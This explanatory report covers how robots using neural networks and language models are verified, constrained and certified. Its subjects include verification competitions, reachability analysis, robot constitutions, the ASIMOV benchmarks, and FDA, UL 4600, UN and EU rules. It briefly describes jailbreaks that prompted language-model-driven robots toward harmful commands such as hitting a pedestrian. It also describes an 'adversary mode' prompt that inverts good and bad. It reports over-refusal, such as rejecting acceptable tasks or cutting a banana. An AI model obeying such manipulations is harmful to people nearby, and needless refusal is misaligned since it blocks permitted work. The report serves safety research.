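Verifying ACAS Xu has since become routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, vibecheck, came second overall in the competition. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

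The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) is a poor guide to what the tools can handle, because the number of inputs and how far each can vary also matter. In this table, a tool "solves" a problem if it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

| Network's purpose | Parameters | What the tools checked | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice across ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
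| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after slight changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | Vehicle shown at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |

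The image generators are the largest networks here, but they have only five inputs, which the problems restrict to small ranges. The result for indoor objects is less encouraging for household robots than it sounds, because the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot rolling over a carpet shakes its camera far more than that.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this doesn't solve the problem. One such network classified 84% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove that the answer was both correct and stable under slight pixel changes for only 66%. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

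The gap is largest for the networks that control the newest robots, such as humanoids that fold laundry. Engineers can't currently prove much about these networks. Many are transformers, the type of network behind language models. The competition's image-classifying transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas OpenVLA, a robot controller released in 2024, has seven billion. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) concludes that verification tools still can't analyze such models well.

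The tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so on one of more than 3,000 problems. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that another program can check.

### The whole robot

A network can meet its specification and still steer a robot into a wall, because each command changes what the network receives next. Reachability analysis accounts for this feedback. It starts with a set of states the robot might be in, such as every position within 10 cm of the centre of a corridor, and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets touches a wall, the modelled robot can't hit one over the steps calculated.

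The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so the software uses slightly larger ones, and the excess can build up. Suppose a robot is e metres from the centre of the corridor, and its controller removes half of that error at each step:

new e = e − 0.5e

A robot that starts within 0.1 m of the centre will be within 0.05 m after one step. But a crude calculation treats the two appearances of e as unrelated, so the first can be 0.1 while the second is −0.1. The calculated distance from the centre can therefore be up to 0.15 m after one step, 0.225 m after two and 0.51 m after four. If the walls are half a metre from the centre, the software warns of a crash even though the robot is steering well.

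Better tools track how the network's output depends on its input, for instance by approximating the network with a polynomial. But Manganaris and colleagues report that these methods need very accurate models and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as simplified cars and drones. Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats disturbances as an opponent trying to make the robot fail. It traditionally does a calculation at every point on a grid of possible states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, but the 14 positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm need 10²⁸. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the answer, which is faster, but those networks must also be checked.

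More precise calculation doesn't help if the model is wrong. If a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and its wheels slip 2% more than the model allows, it will be 20 cm from its calculated position after ten metres. The sets calculated for that point may no longer contain the robot's real position. Engineers can allow for more slip, but every allowance makes the sets larger. People's movements need the largest allowance, because someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds, which covers most rooms.

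In one group of the competition's problems, tools had to prove that a controller would keep a drone stable or find a counterexample. The best tools solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the problems modelled the drone's physics with a small neural network, so the proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the network matches its physics.

Cameras need a similar substitute. For a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two inputs that vary the scene. They then joined the two networks so that the tools could check them as one. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but a real camera could take far more. If the generator can't produce an image with a person on the taxiway, for example, the proofs don't cover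 that case.

### Defining "pedestrian" and "harm"

The main objection to formal proof is that nobody can write a complete formal definition of "pedestrian" or "harm". To prove that a car never hits a pedestrian, a verifier needs a precise way to tell which images contain one. Pedestrians can be in wheelchairs or costumes, or mostly hidden, like the woman whose raised leg was the only part of her that the Cruise robotaxi's tracking sensors could detect. The best available test for a pedestrian is usually another neural network, which would itself need verifying.

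Researchers often prove something easier than safety, such as that a network gives the same answer when an image's pixels change slightly. This could be true for every photograph in a collection, and the network could still miss a child in a pose that none of them shows. "Harm" is even harder to define, since it could include frightening someone or delaying an ambulance.

Defenders of proof can answer that many useful properties don't require definitions of objects such as a hand or a person. An engineer can prove, without defining a hand, that a gripper's software never commands more than a set force, because the limit is the same for hands, cups and tables. This is a good answer for force and speed limits, but it is less convincing for a car, which has to tell people from plastic bags because it can't brake hard for every bag.

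Engineers can also state their assumptions and use a runtime monitor to check that these remain true. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend giving each learned component a contract that states the conditions it needs and the requirements its output should meet under those conditions. A vision system that outputs "pedestrian" should also supply the evidence, the place and time to which the label applies, the uncertainty, and the conditions in which the label is reliable. Outside those conditions it should report "unknown", so that the planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

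A monitor can easily check some of these assumptions, such as that there is enough light or that the data arrived on time, but it can't easily check the most important one, which is that the vision system hasn't missed anybody.

A third option is to combine proof with other evidence. Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) call this corroborative verification in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They used model checking, simulation and physical experiments to study a robot handing an object to a person. The model checker covers every path through a simplified model. The simulator represents movement in more detail but can try only a sample of cases, and the experiments are fully realistic but few. When the results disagree, the researchers look for the reason and correct the models or the requirements until the results agree.

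This is probably the best of the three answers to the problem of definitions, because a person in an experiment can say that a handover hurt or frightened them without having to define harm. The methods can still agree misleadingly if they share a mistake. If the model, the simulator and the experiments all assume that the person reaches for the object with an open hand, none of them will show what happens when someone grabs the robot's wrist.

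### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal, which covers AI systems in general, has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

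The world model can include uncertainty instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the guarantee can be a limit on a probability. For a care robot, the model might include the probabilities of a resident's possible movements, and the specification might limit the chance of a dangerous impact to one in a million per hour.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues against relying on proofs of safety. A proof is about a symbolic model, so it applies to the physical world only as far as that model is accurate. For many serious dangers, particularly those involving human bodies and behaviour, nobody has an accurate enough model or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical machine to check that it still matched the model.

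Confidence in the world model limits how strong a guarantee can be. Suppose a verifier proves that the care robot has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously injuring anyone in a year. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something that makes the robot dangerous, nobody should be more than about 99.9% confident that the robot is safe. Raising that limit would take a better model rather than a better proof.

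AI has made the verifier the most plausible part of the proposal. If two people with an AI programming tool can build one of the world's best network verifiers in two months, a shortage of tools may not hold engineers back for long. But even with better tools, researchers can learn how often a confused resident grabs a robot's arm only by watching residents. Dickson's criticism is therefore strongest for robots in homes and on streets, and weaker for a robot arm in a fenced-off cell, where engineers control most of what the model has to describe.

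### Using language models to draft specifications

Writing specifications takes experts a lot of time, and language models can do some of the work. Zheng and colleagues suggest using them to extract requirements from ordinary documents, turn them into formal rules and point out missing assumptions. Before trusting the results, engineers would check that each rule is correctly written, can be satisfied, matches the original requirement and fits the system's observed behaviour.

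A small slip can change a rule completely. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room when the room is busy. With G meaning "always", as before, the rule is:

G (busy → not in the room)

The survey prints the formula without the brackets, so by the usual convention "always" applies only to "busy". The formula then means that if the room is busy forever, the robot must not start in it. A robot that interrupted every meeting would satisfy this as long as the room was empty at some point.

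The survey's explanation makes the meaning clear, so readers probably won't be misled. But a verifier works only from the formula, and could prove that the disruptive robot complies with it. The version without brackets would pass the first two checks because it is correctly written and easy to satisfy. An engineer could catch the mistake by comparing the formula with the original requirement, or by testing it on a simulated run in which the robot enters during a meeting, which the formula would wrongly accept.

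Even the version with brackets needs more work. If someone walks into the empty room while the robot is cleaning it, the robot immediately breaks the rule, however quickly it leaves. The staff would probably want to give it a few seconds to leave, and the engineers would have to ask them how many.

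## Can written principles, revised by testing, replace a fixed ranking?

A robot can obey every rule about speed, force and distance and still melt a plastic tray by putting a hot pan on it. To avoid this, the robot needs to know that the pan is hot and that plastic melts. Nobody could write a formula for every pair of objects that shouldn't touch, so developers increasingly use neural networks that have learned such facts from text and pictures. In many new robots, a vision-language model, which reads images and instructions and answers in words, plans each step. A vision-language-action model then turns the step into motor commands.

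*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" to mean avoiding hazards that depend on what things are and what they mean to people. One of its examples of a hazard is giving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

Because these models read ordinary language, developers can write rules for them in it. A *robot constitution* is a list of such rules, which developers put in the prompt of the model that chooses or reviews the robot's actions. Roboticists once dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody could turn an English sentence into code. Now anyone can paste the laws into a prompt, but it is hard to get a model to apply them reliably.

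### AutoRT

An early robot constitution came from Google DeepMind. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months to collect training data from 77,000 attempts at tasks. Each robot had one arm on a mobile base and found its own tasks:

1. A vision-language model described what the camera showed and listed some of the objects.
2. A language model, with the constitution in its prompt, proposed things to do with them.
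3. The language model then reviewed the proposals, again with the constitution in its prompt. It either rejected a task or assigned it to a simple picking program, a learned controller or a human operator.
4. The software picked one of the accepted tasks at random.

The constitution began with an altered version of Asimov's laws. The researchers removed the duty to prevent harm, because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to request something that endangered a robot than the reverse. Other rules barred tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book. The constitution therefore still had a fixed ranking at the top, written in English.

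In a sample of 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, 31 of which were unsafe or impossible. The review rejected 17 of the 31, and human operators refused the 14 it let through. The review also rejected 28 acceptable tasks.

The researchers also set up scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, only 18% of the proposed tasks were acceptable. Adding the constitution to the proposal prompt raised the share to 70%, and using it in the review as well raised the share to 83%. Five of the 30 tasks that passed both steps were still unsuitable.

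Ahn and colleagues added other protections to the constitution, because putting rules in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. The robots paused if the force on a joint exceeded a limit, and each had a stop button. A person kept all the robots in sight unless a barrier enclosed them. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand. Because of these protections, the seven months are weak evidence of how safely the robots would have behaved with only the constitution.

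### Writing rules from imagined accidents

The AutoRT researchers wrote their rules by hand, so the rules covered only what they had thought of. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, automated the writing. For each video frame of an ordinary home or office, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew the changed scene. Gemini then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, cutting a leg off the table might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler. In the same step, Gemini wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

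The researchers also used 338,265 injury reports from American emergency departments in 2023. Gemini turned these into short scenes with a choice of actions. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway before students change classes, and can put out warning signs or leave. The reports supplied test questions, but the rules in the robot constitutions came only from the images. Some constitutions still improved the answers to the injury questions, which is mild evidence that the rules apply beyond the scenes that produced them.

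To turn thousands of rules into a constitution, the software went through them one by one. It added a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it created no ethical conflict. The software could then amend the result in a loop:

1. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong.
2. It rewrites the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it can't find another counterexample.

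For example, a robot that strictly obeyed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because the operation injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

This is revision by testing only in a weak sense, because the model generates hypothetical counterexamples and the loop has no step that checks whether the new wording leads to better decisions.

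### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues measured the effect of constitutions with the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions that each describe a situation, sometimes with a picture, and give an instruction. A model with a constitution must judge whether the instruction violates it, while a model without one must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements, and guessing would score about 50%.

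The researchers also ran an "adversary" mode, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution strictly. This imitates a model that someone has tampered with. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
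| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person" after one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 rules from images after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average score across the two modes for the longest constitution in the table. Without a constitution, the average is 58.6%, but most of that difference comes from adversary mode. For a robot that nobody has tampered with, the longest constitution cut errors by about a quarter, raising the score from 83.6% to 87.7%.

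Even that may overstate the benefit of a constitution. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the question they asked without a constitution was more ambiguous. They also compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so chance probably inflated the top score a little. The questions had only 1,140 human labels, so chance alone could move a score by about a percentage point. The 32 unamended rules made the model less accurate in normal mode than it was with no constitution.

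The gain in adversary mode is more convincing. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, doesn't depend on a sense of good and bad, so reversing that sense has little effect on it. The danger is also real, since Robey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers could prompt robots controlled by language models to take harmful actions.

Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving commands from those attacks, such as one to hit a pedestrian, and had a separate model review them. The reviewer caught all seven with the best constitutions, but it also caught all seven without a constitution when it was prompted to reason first and reminded that the scene was real. Having a second model check the commands may therefore matter as much as the constitution, provided nobody has tampered with the second model too.

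### A short ranked list or a long amended one?

In normal mode, the longest constitution was about 800 times as long as Asimov's Three Laws but only 2.6 percentage points more accurate. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that such scores mostly reflect the model's own judgement, since three words contain very little guidance. The accuracy of a short constitution therefore depends heavily on the model that interprets it.

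A long constitution is hard for people to check. The longest has nearly 298,000 characters and would take about three hours to read, and its rules average around 400 words. The model also has to process the whole constitution with every question, which slows the robot down. A set of 32 rules drawn from science fiction and amended twice was a better compromise. It scored 85.8% in normal mode and 78.9% in adversary mode, and a person could read its roughly 12,500 characters in ten minutes.

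A readable constitution lets people find and change a bad rule. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Most households would delete it, but a hospital might keep it. In a live video test, the reviewing model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, citing a rule about fragile items. Because the model cited the rule, the researchers could see what had caused the mistake, which they couldn't have learned by inspecting the network's parameters.

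Long lists handle conflicts between rules less well. One constitution of 64 rules ranks people's safety above the robot's goals but leaves most of the other rules unranked. One rule requires the robot to deal with potential problems proactively, and another requires it to get consent before doing anything. If milk is about to boil over while the cook is on the phone, the robot could turn down the heat or interrupt the call to ask. The model has to choose, and it may choose differently next time. A rulebook can also leave rules unranked, but developers can at least list the unranked pairs and settle them before the robot is in use.

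Amending the text can also undo something that worked. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses its existing preferences. Amending a constitution carries no such guarantee. Ten rounds of amendment made Asimov's laws less accurate in both modes. Sermanet and colleagues also found that amended rules drifted towards similar general statements, and they left detecting conflicts to future work. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping an amendment only if it improves the score on questions the amending model hasn't seen.

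### Newer tests and newer models

The first benchmark mostly asked for a yes or no. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three harder parts:

- 319 written scenes based on injury reports, with questions about the likely injury and the effect of a proposed action
- 287 generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds, in which the model must find the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury
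- 164 pictures with a limit on what the robot can do, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", in which the model must point to objects it can safely handle

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, then the leading models, were evidently better at recognizing danger than at working out whether a particular robot could handle it. They identified the likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average, but were much worse at judging whether an action was safe, with a best score of 74%. On the pictures, the models broke the stated limit between 38.6% and 75% of the time, most often because they misjudged what the robot's gripper could hold.

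Robotics models have since improved a great deal. In April 2026, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, called that model Google's safest for robotics so far. Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, followed in July. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists Google's results for both, alongside two general-purpose models:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people nearby (1 m) |
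| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

The score for following instructions shows that a current model can obey a short, explicit limit nearly every time. It isn't evidence that a model can follow a long constitution, which has far more rules, and vaguer ones. The results for ER 1.6 also show that a model can be the "safest yet" and still fail about half the questions on a later test.

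Google also introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic with the new models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These tests are closer to the decisions a household robot has to make than questions about a single picture are.

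### From a correct answer to safe behaviour

A robot can cause an accident even if its model gives the right answer about a picture. The planner might correctly choose a metal trivet for a hot pan, but the hand might drop the pan on the way. In Google's tests on a physical humanoid, which Utomo also lists, the robot successfully picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7%. Most such failures are probably harmless, but a question-and-answer benchmark doesn't measure them.

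Safety also depends on timing. In the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to step in was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than a metre in that time. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, so a person approaching at the same walking speed could be 2.4 m from the robot in one image and 0.9 m away in the next. The model might classify both images correctly and still react too late, so the robot needs a faster sensor for stopping.

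Google has tried this on a real robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or failures, so it shows that the model can do this, but not how reliably. A more useful test would have outside engineers put the robot in unfamiliar kitchens, with real pans and trays, and count how often it fails.

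In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who work outside Google, make a similar criticism of existing tests. They argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgement don't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and decides safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences. It is a useful check on Google's results because different people chose the hazards, but it also uses visual scenarios instead of a moving robot.

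The benchmark and the model may also miss the same hazards. Gemini generated many of the ASIMOV questions, and Google uses the benchmark to test Gemini. If Gemini fails to recognize a hazard, it may neither generate a question about it nor avoid it in a kitchen. Human raters can correct wrong answers, but they only label existing questions. Jindal and colleagues also removed questions on which raters disagreed, which makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous situations in which a robot most needs good judgement.

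The developers' best answer to this is the injury reports, which record what actually hurt people, including accidents that no model would have predicted. But nearly all of these injuries happened without a robot present, so a model can learn from them about mandoline slicers and wet floors but very little about hazards that involve robots, such as a sleeve caught in a gripper.

Compliance is also a matter of probability. A score of 97.9% means about one error in 48 answers. At that rate, a care robot that made 100 decisions of similar difficulty each day would break its instructions about twice a day. Real decisions may be easier than test questions, so the true rate could be much lower, but a small test can't establish that. Even a perfect score on the 164 pictures in ASIMOV-2.0 would support only an error rate below about 2%, by the same formula used for road miles.

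### Layers of protection

Google's developers don't claim that written principles are enough. Sermanet and colleagues offer their constitutions for research only, not for uses that need safety guarantees. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining the model that moves the robot with a reasoning model that recognizes hazards and separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most accidents. It also states that the models can stop for people but are not a guaranteed safety-rated system for doing so.

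This reply is good when several layers can catch the same hazard. If the planner fails to detect a person, a force limit can still reduce the injury. The reply is weaker for the hot pan or the peanuts, because a force limit can't detect heat or an allergy. For hazards like these, the reasoning model may be the only layer that could detect the problem. A second model could review its decisions, as in the driving test, but two models that learned from similar data may miss the same hazards.

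Google's own terms reflect these limits. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for Google DeepMind's newest planner, forbids using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. The ban would almost certainly cover a robot that hands hot coffee to care-home residents.

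## How can a robot that changes after approval be certified?

Google released one robotics planning model in April 2026 and its successor in July, so a robot that an assessor tested in spring could be running a different planner by late summer. Certification traditionally assumes that a product won't change after approval. An assessor examines one example, and the maker promises that every copy will match it. This works well for a kettle, because every kettle sold has the same heating element as the one tested.

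Most evidence about a robot's safety is also specific to one version of the robot. A proof about a neural network covers one set of parameters, and test miles count in full only for the software that drove them. After a change, engineers have to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. That is difficult because a change in one part of the software can cause a fault in another, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses.

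### Three ways a robot can change

Most changes are updates that the maker sends out. The maker knows what it altered and when, and can test the new version first.

A robot can also learn during use, as the four-legged forest robot did when it trained on the occasions its trusted controller took over. If 1,000 household robots each learn from their own home, they soon become 1,000 different versions, and no assessor has tested any of them.

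Finally, the surroundings can change while the robot stays the same. Suppose a care home replaces its carpet with polished vinyl, which reduces a robot's maximum deceleration from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². A robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds now needs about 1.4 m to stop instead of 0.86 m. Nobody has altered the product, so a law that requires new approval for altered products doesn't apply.

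### Freezing the robot and approving it again

The simplest answer is to switch off learning, freeze the software and require a new approval for every significant change. American medical-device law works this way by default. A maker must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

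FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its maker retrains it and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new FDA review before adding prediction to the program's approved uses.

Freezing the approved version makes it clear which version the evidence describes. It is also practical when a computer can quickly repeat the checks after each change. If engineers retrained the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, today's best tools could solve all 186 benchmark problems again in at most about six hours. Repeating 275 million miles of road tests would take far longer.

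The drawback is that a known fault stays in use until the regulator approves the repair. Freezing also does nothing about the vinyl floor.

### Approving a plan of changes in advance

A maker can also ask the FDA to approve future changes at the same time as the device, by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022.

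A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, keeps this structure. The protocol itself has four components. The table applies this structure to an imaginary care robot whose maker wants to retrain the network that detects people.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | Care robot example |
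| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain the detector to cause fewer needless stops |
| Protocol: data management | How the maker will collect data and keep test data separate | Test on images from homes that supplied no training data |
| Protocol: retraining | What may change, and what triggers retraining | Only the detector, after every 10,000 new images |
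| Protocol: performance evaluation | The tests, measurements and pass marks | Must find at least 98.5% of people within 3 m |
| Protocol: update procedures | How the maker will install the update, tell users and monitor the results | Install while the robot is charging, and notify staff |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | Fewer needless stops, but perhaps more missed wheelchair users |

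If an update misses a pass mark and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and drop the update. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan for restoring the previous version, which would be useful if a robot started bumping into people after an update.

The maker should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. Suppose the robot's detector originally finds 99% of people, and an update passes if it is no more than half a percentage point worse than the version before it. After six updates, the detector could find only 96% and so miss four times as many people, although every update passed. If each update also had to be within half a point of the original, the detection rate could not fall below 98.5%.

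A maker could also keep retraining until a version passes by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. The FDA makes this harder by asking makers to keep test data away from developers during training and to repeat a failed test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. An assessor should still ask how many versions the maker tried.

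Makers must keep strictly to their plans. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan includes this change, but the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it will need a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device.

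Plans can also cover devices that learn during use. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that makers limit how much these can change. A plan must state whether every device will change the same way or each will adapt to its own site. For the care robot, the limits might allow the software to learn a resident's usual route to the kitchen but never to reduce the distance the robot keeps from people.

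This approach suits robots whose makers can predict what they will want to improve. It is less suitable for repairs, because a maker who foresees a fault will usually fix it before release. It also can't accommodate a robot that keeps acquiring new tasks. The care robot's approved use covers better person detection but not learning to fry eggs.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, takes a third approach. It lists what the maker's safety case must address but doesn't prescribe specific tests or a number of test miles. The maker must also keep the safety case valid after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators to check its claims.

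For example, a safety case might claim that a care robot bumps into someone it hasn't detected at most once in 10,000 hours. If 1,000 robots each work ten hours a day, the maker should expect an average of no more than one contact a day across the fleet. Suppose the maker releases an update and the robots' bumpers record 12 contacts in the next five days. If the claim were still true, 12 or more contacts in five days would occur less than 1% of the time. The maker should therefore withdraw the update or find another cause, such as a new floor.

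An indicator like this can detect all three kinds of change, because it measures what happens instead of what the maker altered. But it needs a large fleet. With ten robots instead of 1,000, the maker would expect one contact every 100 days, and a dangerous update could go unnoticed for months. The indicator also detects a problem only after the robots have bumped into people, so a good safety case includes earlier warnings, such as near misses.

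The maker writes the safety argument and chooses the thresholds, so it has an incentive to choose easy ones. UL 4600 therefore calls for an independent assessment. The assessor needs access to the raw records, because a robot that fails to log contacts will appear safe.

### The UN rules for automated driving

The new UN rules bring a similar approach to vehicle law. They rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). UN News adds that the safety management system must cover the vehicle's whole life and be audited, and that simulators must meet credibility criteria.

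The rules are not yet in force. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote in June 2026, but they can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The forum also adopted a companion text, a Global Technical Regulation, under a separate agreement that includes the United States. The regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement it through its own regulatory process.

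Neither text fully settles how to handle updates. In May 2026 the drafting group still had to work on system updates and thresholds, and on how to carry out in-service monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs). Without a clear threshold, a maker may not know which updates need fresh approval. A new map label is probably trivial and a new prediction network is probably not, but many updates fall in between. A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles for June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, rightly describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework.

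### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive and cover many robots that aren't vehicles or medical devices. It is stricter than the directive about safety functions that can change by themselves. According to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, an outside body must assess any safety component or embedded system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

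The requirement applies only to systems that ensure a safety function. If a robot's person detector triggers its emergency stop and keeps learning in use, the maker can't certify the detector without outside assessment. A program that learns to fold towels would not need outside assessment on this ground. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a network that the maker trains once and then freezes, because it doesn't evolve unless the maker updates it.

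The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct the machine at any time. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. If someone changes a machine in a way its maker did not foresee or plan, and the change creates a serious enough new hazard, that person can take on all the legal duties of a manufacturer. As with the FDA's plans, makers benefit from thinking about changes in advance.

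Until July 2026, robot makers expected to have to meet the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act as well as those of its Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French workplace-risk body EUROGIP, explains that machinery no longer has to meet the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems directly, so a maker should not need a separate assessment under that law. The European Commission will instead write health and safety requirements for AI into machinery law, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

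DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby, claims in *AI omnibus* (2026) that this will save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in its first year. Medical devices didn't get the same treatment, so a surgical robot could still fall under both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

Outside assessors will have to judge learning safety systems from January 2027, possibly before the Commission has finished its requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery-specific ones exist, but must assess the risks even where no standard is available.

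### Humanoids that fall when the power goes

As a last resort, an industrial arm can usually cut power to its motors and lock its joints with brakes so that it stays where it is, but a humanoid that loses power falls over.

If a robot of height L toppled stiffly, like a tree, its head would reach the floor at a speed of:

v = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a robot 1.7 m tall, the result is about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Real joints would probably buckle and reduce the speed, but a 60 kg machine could still badly injure a care-home resident standing next to it.

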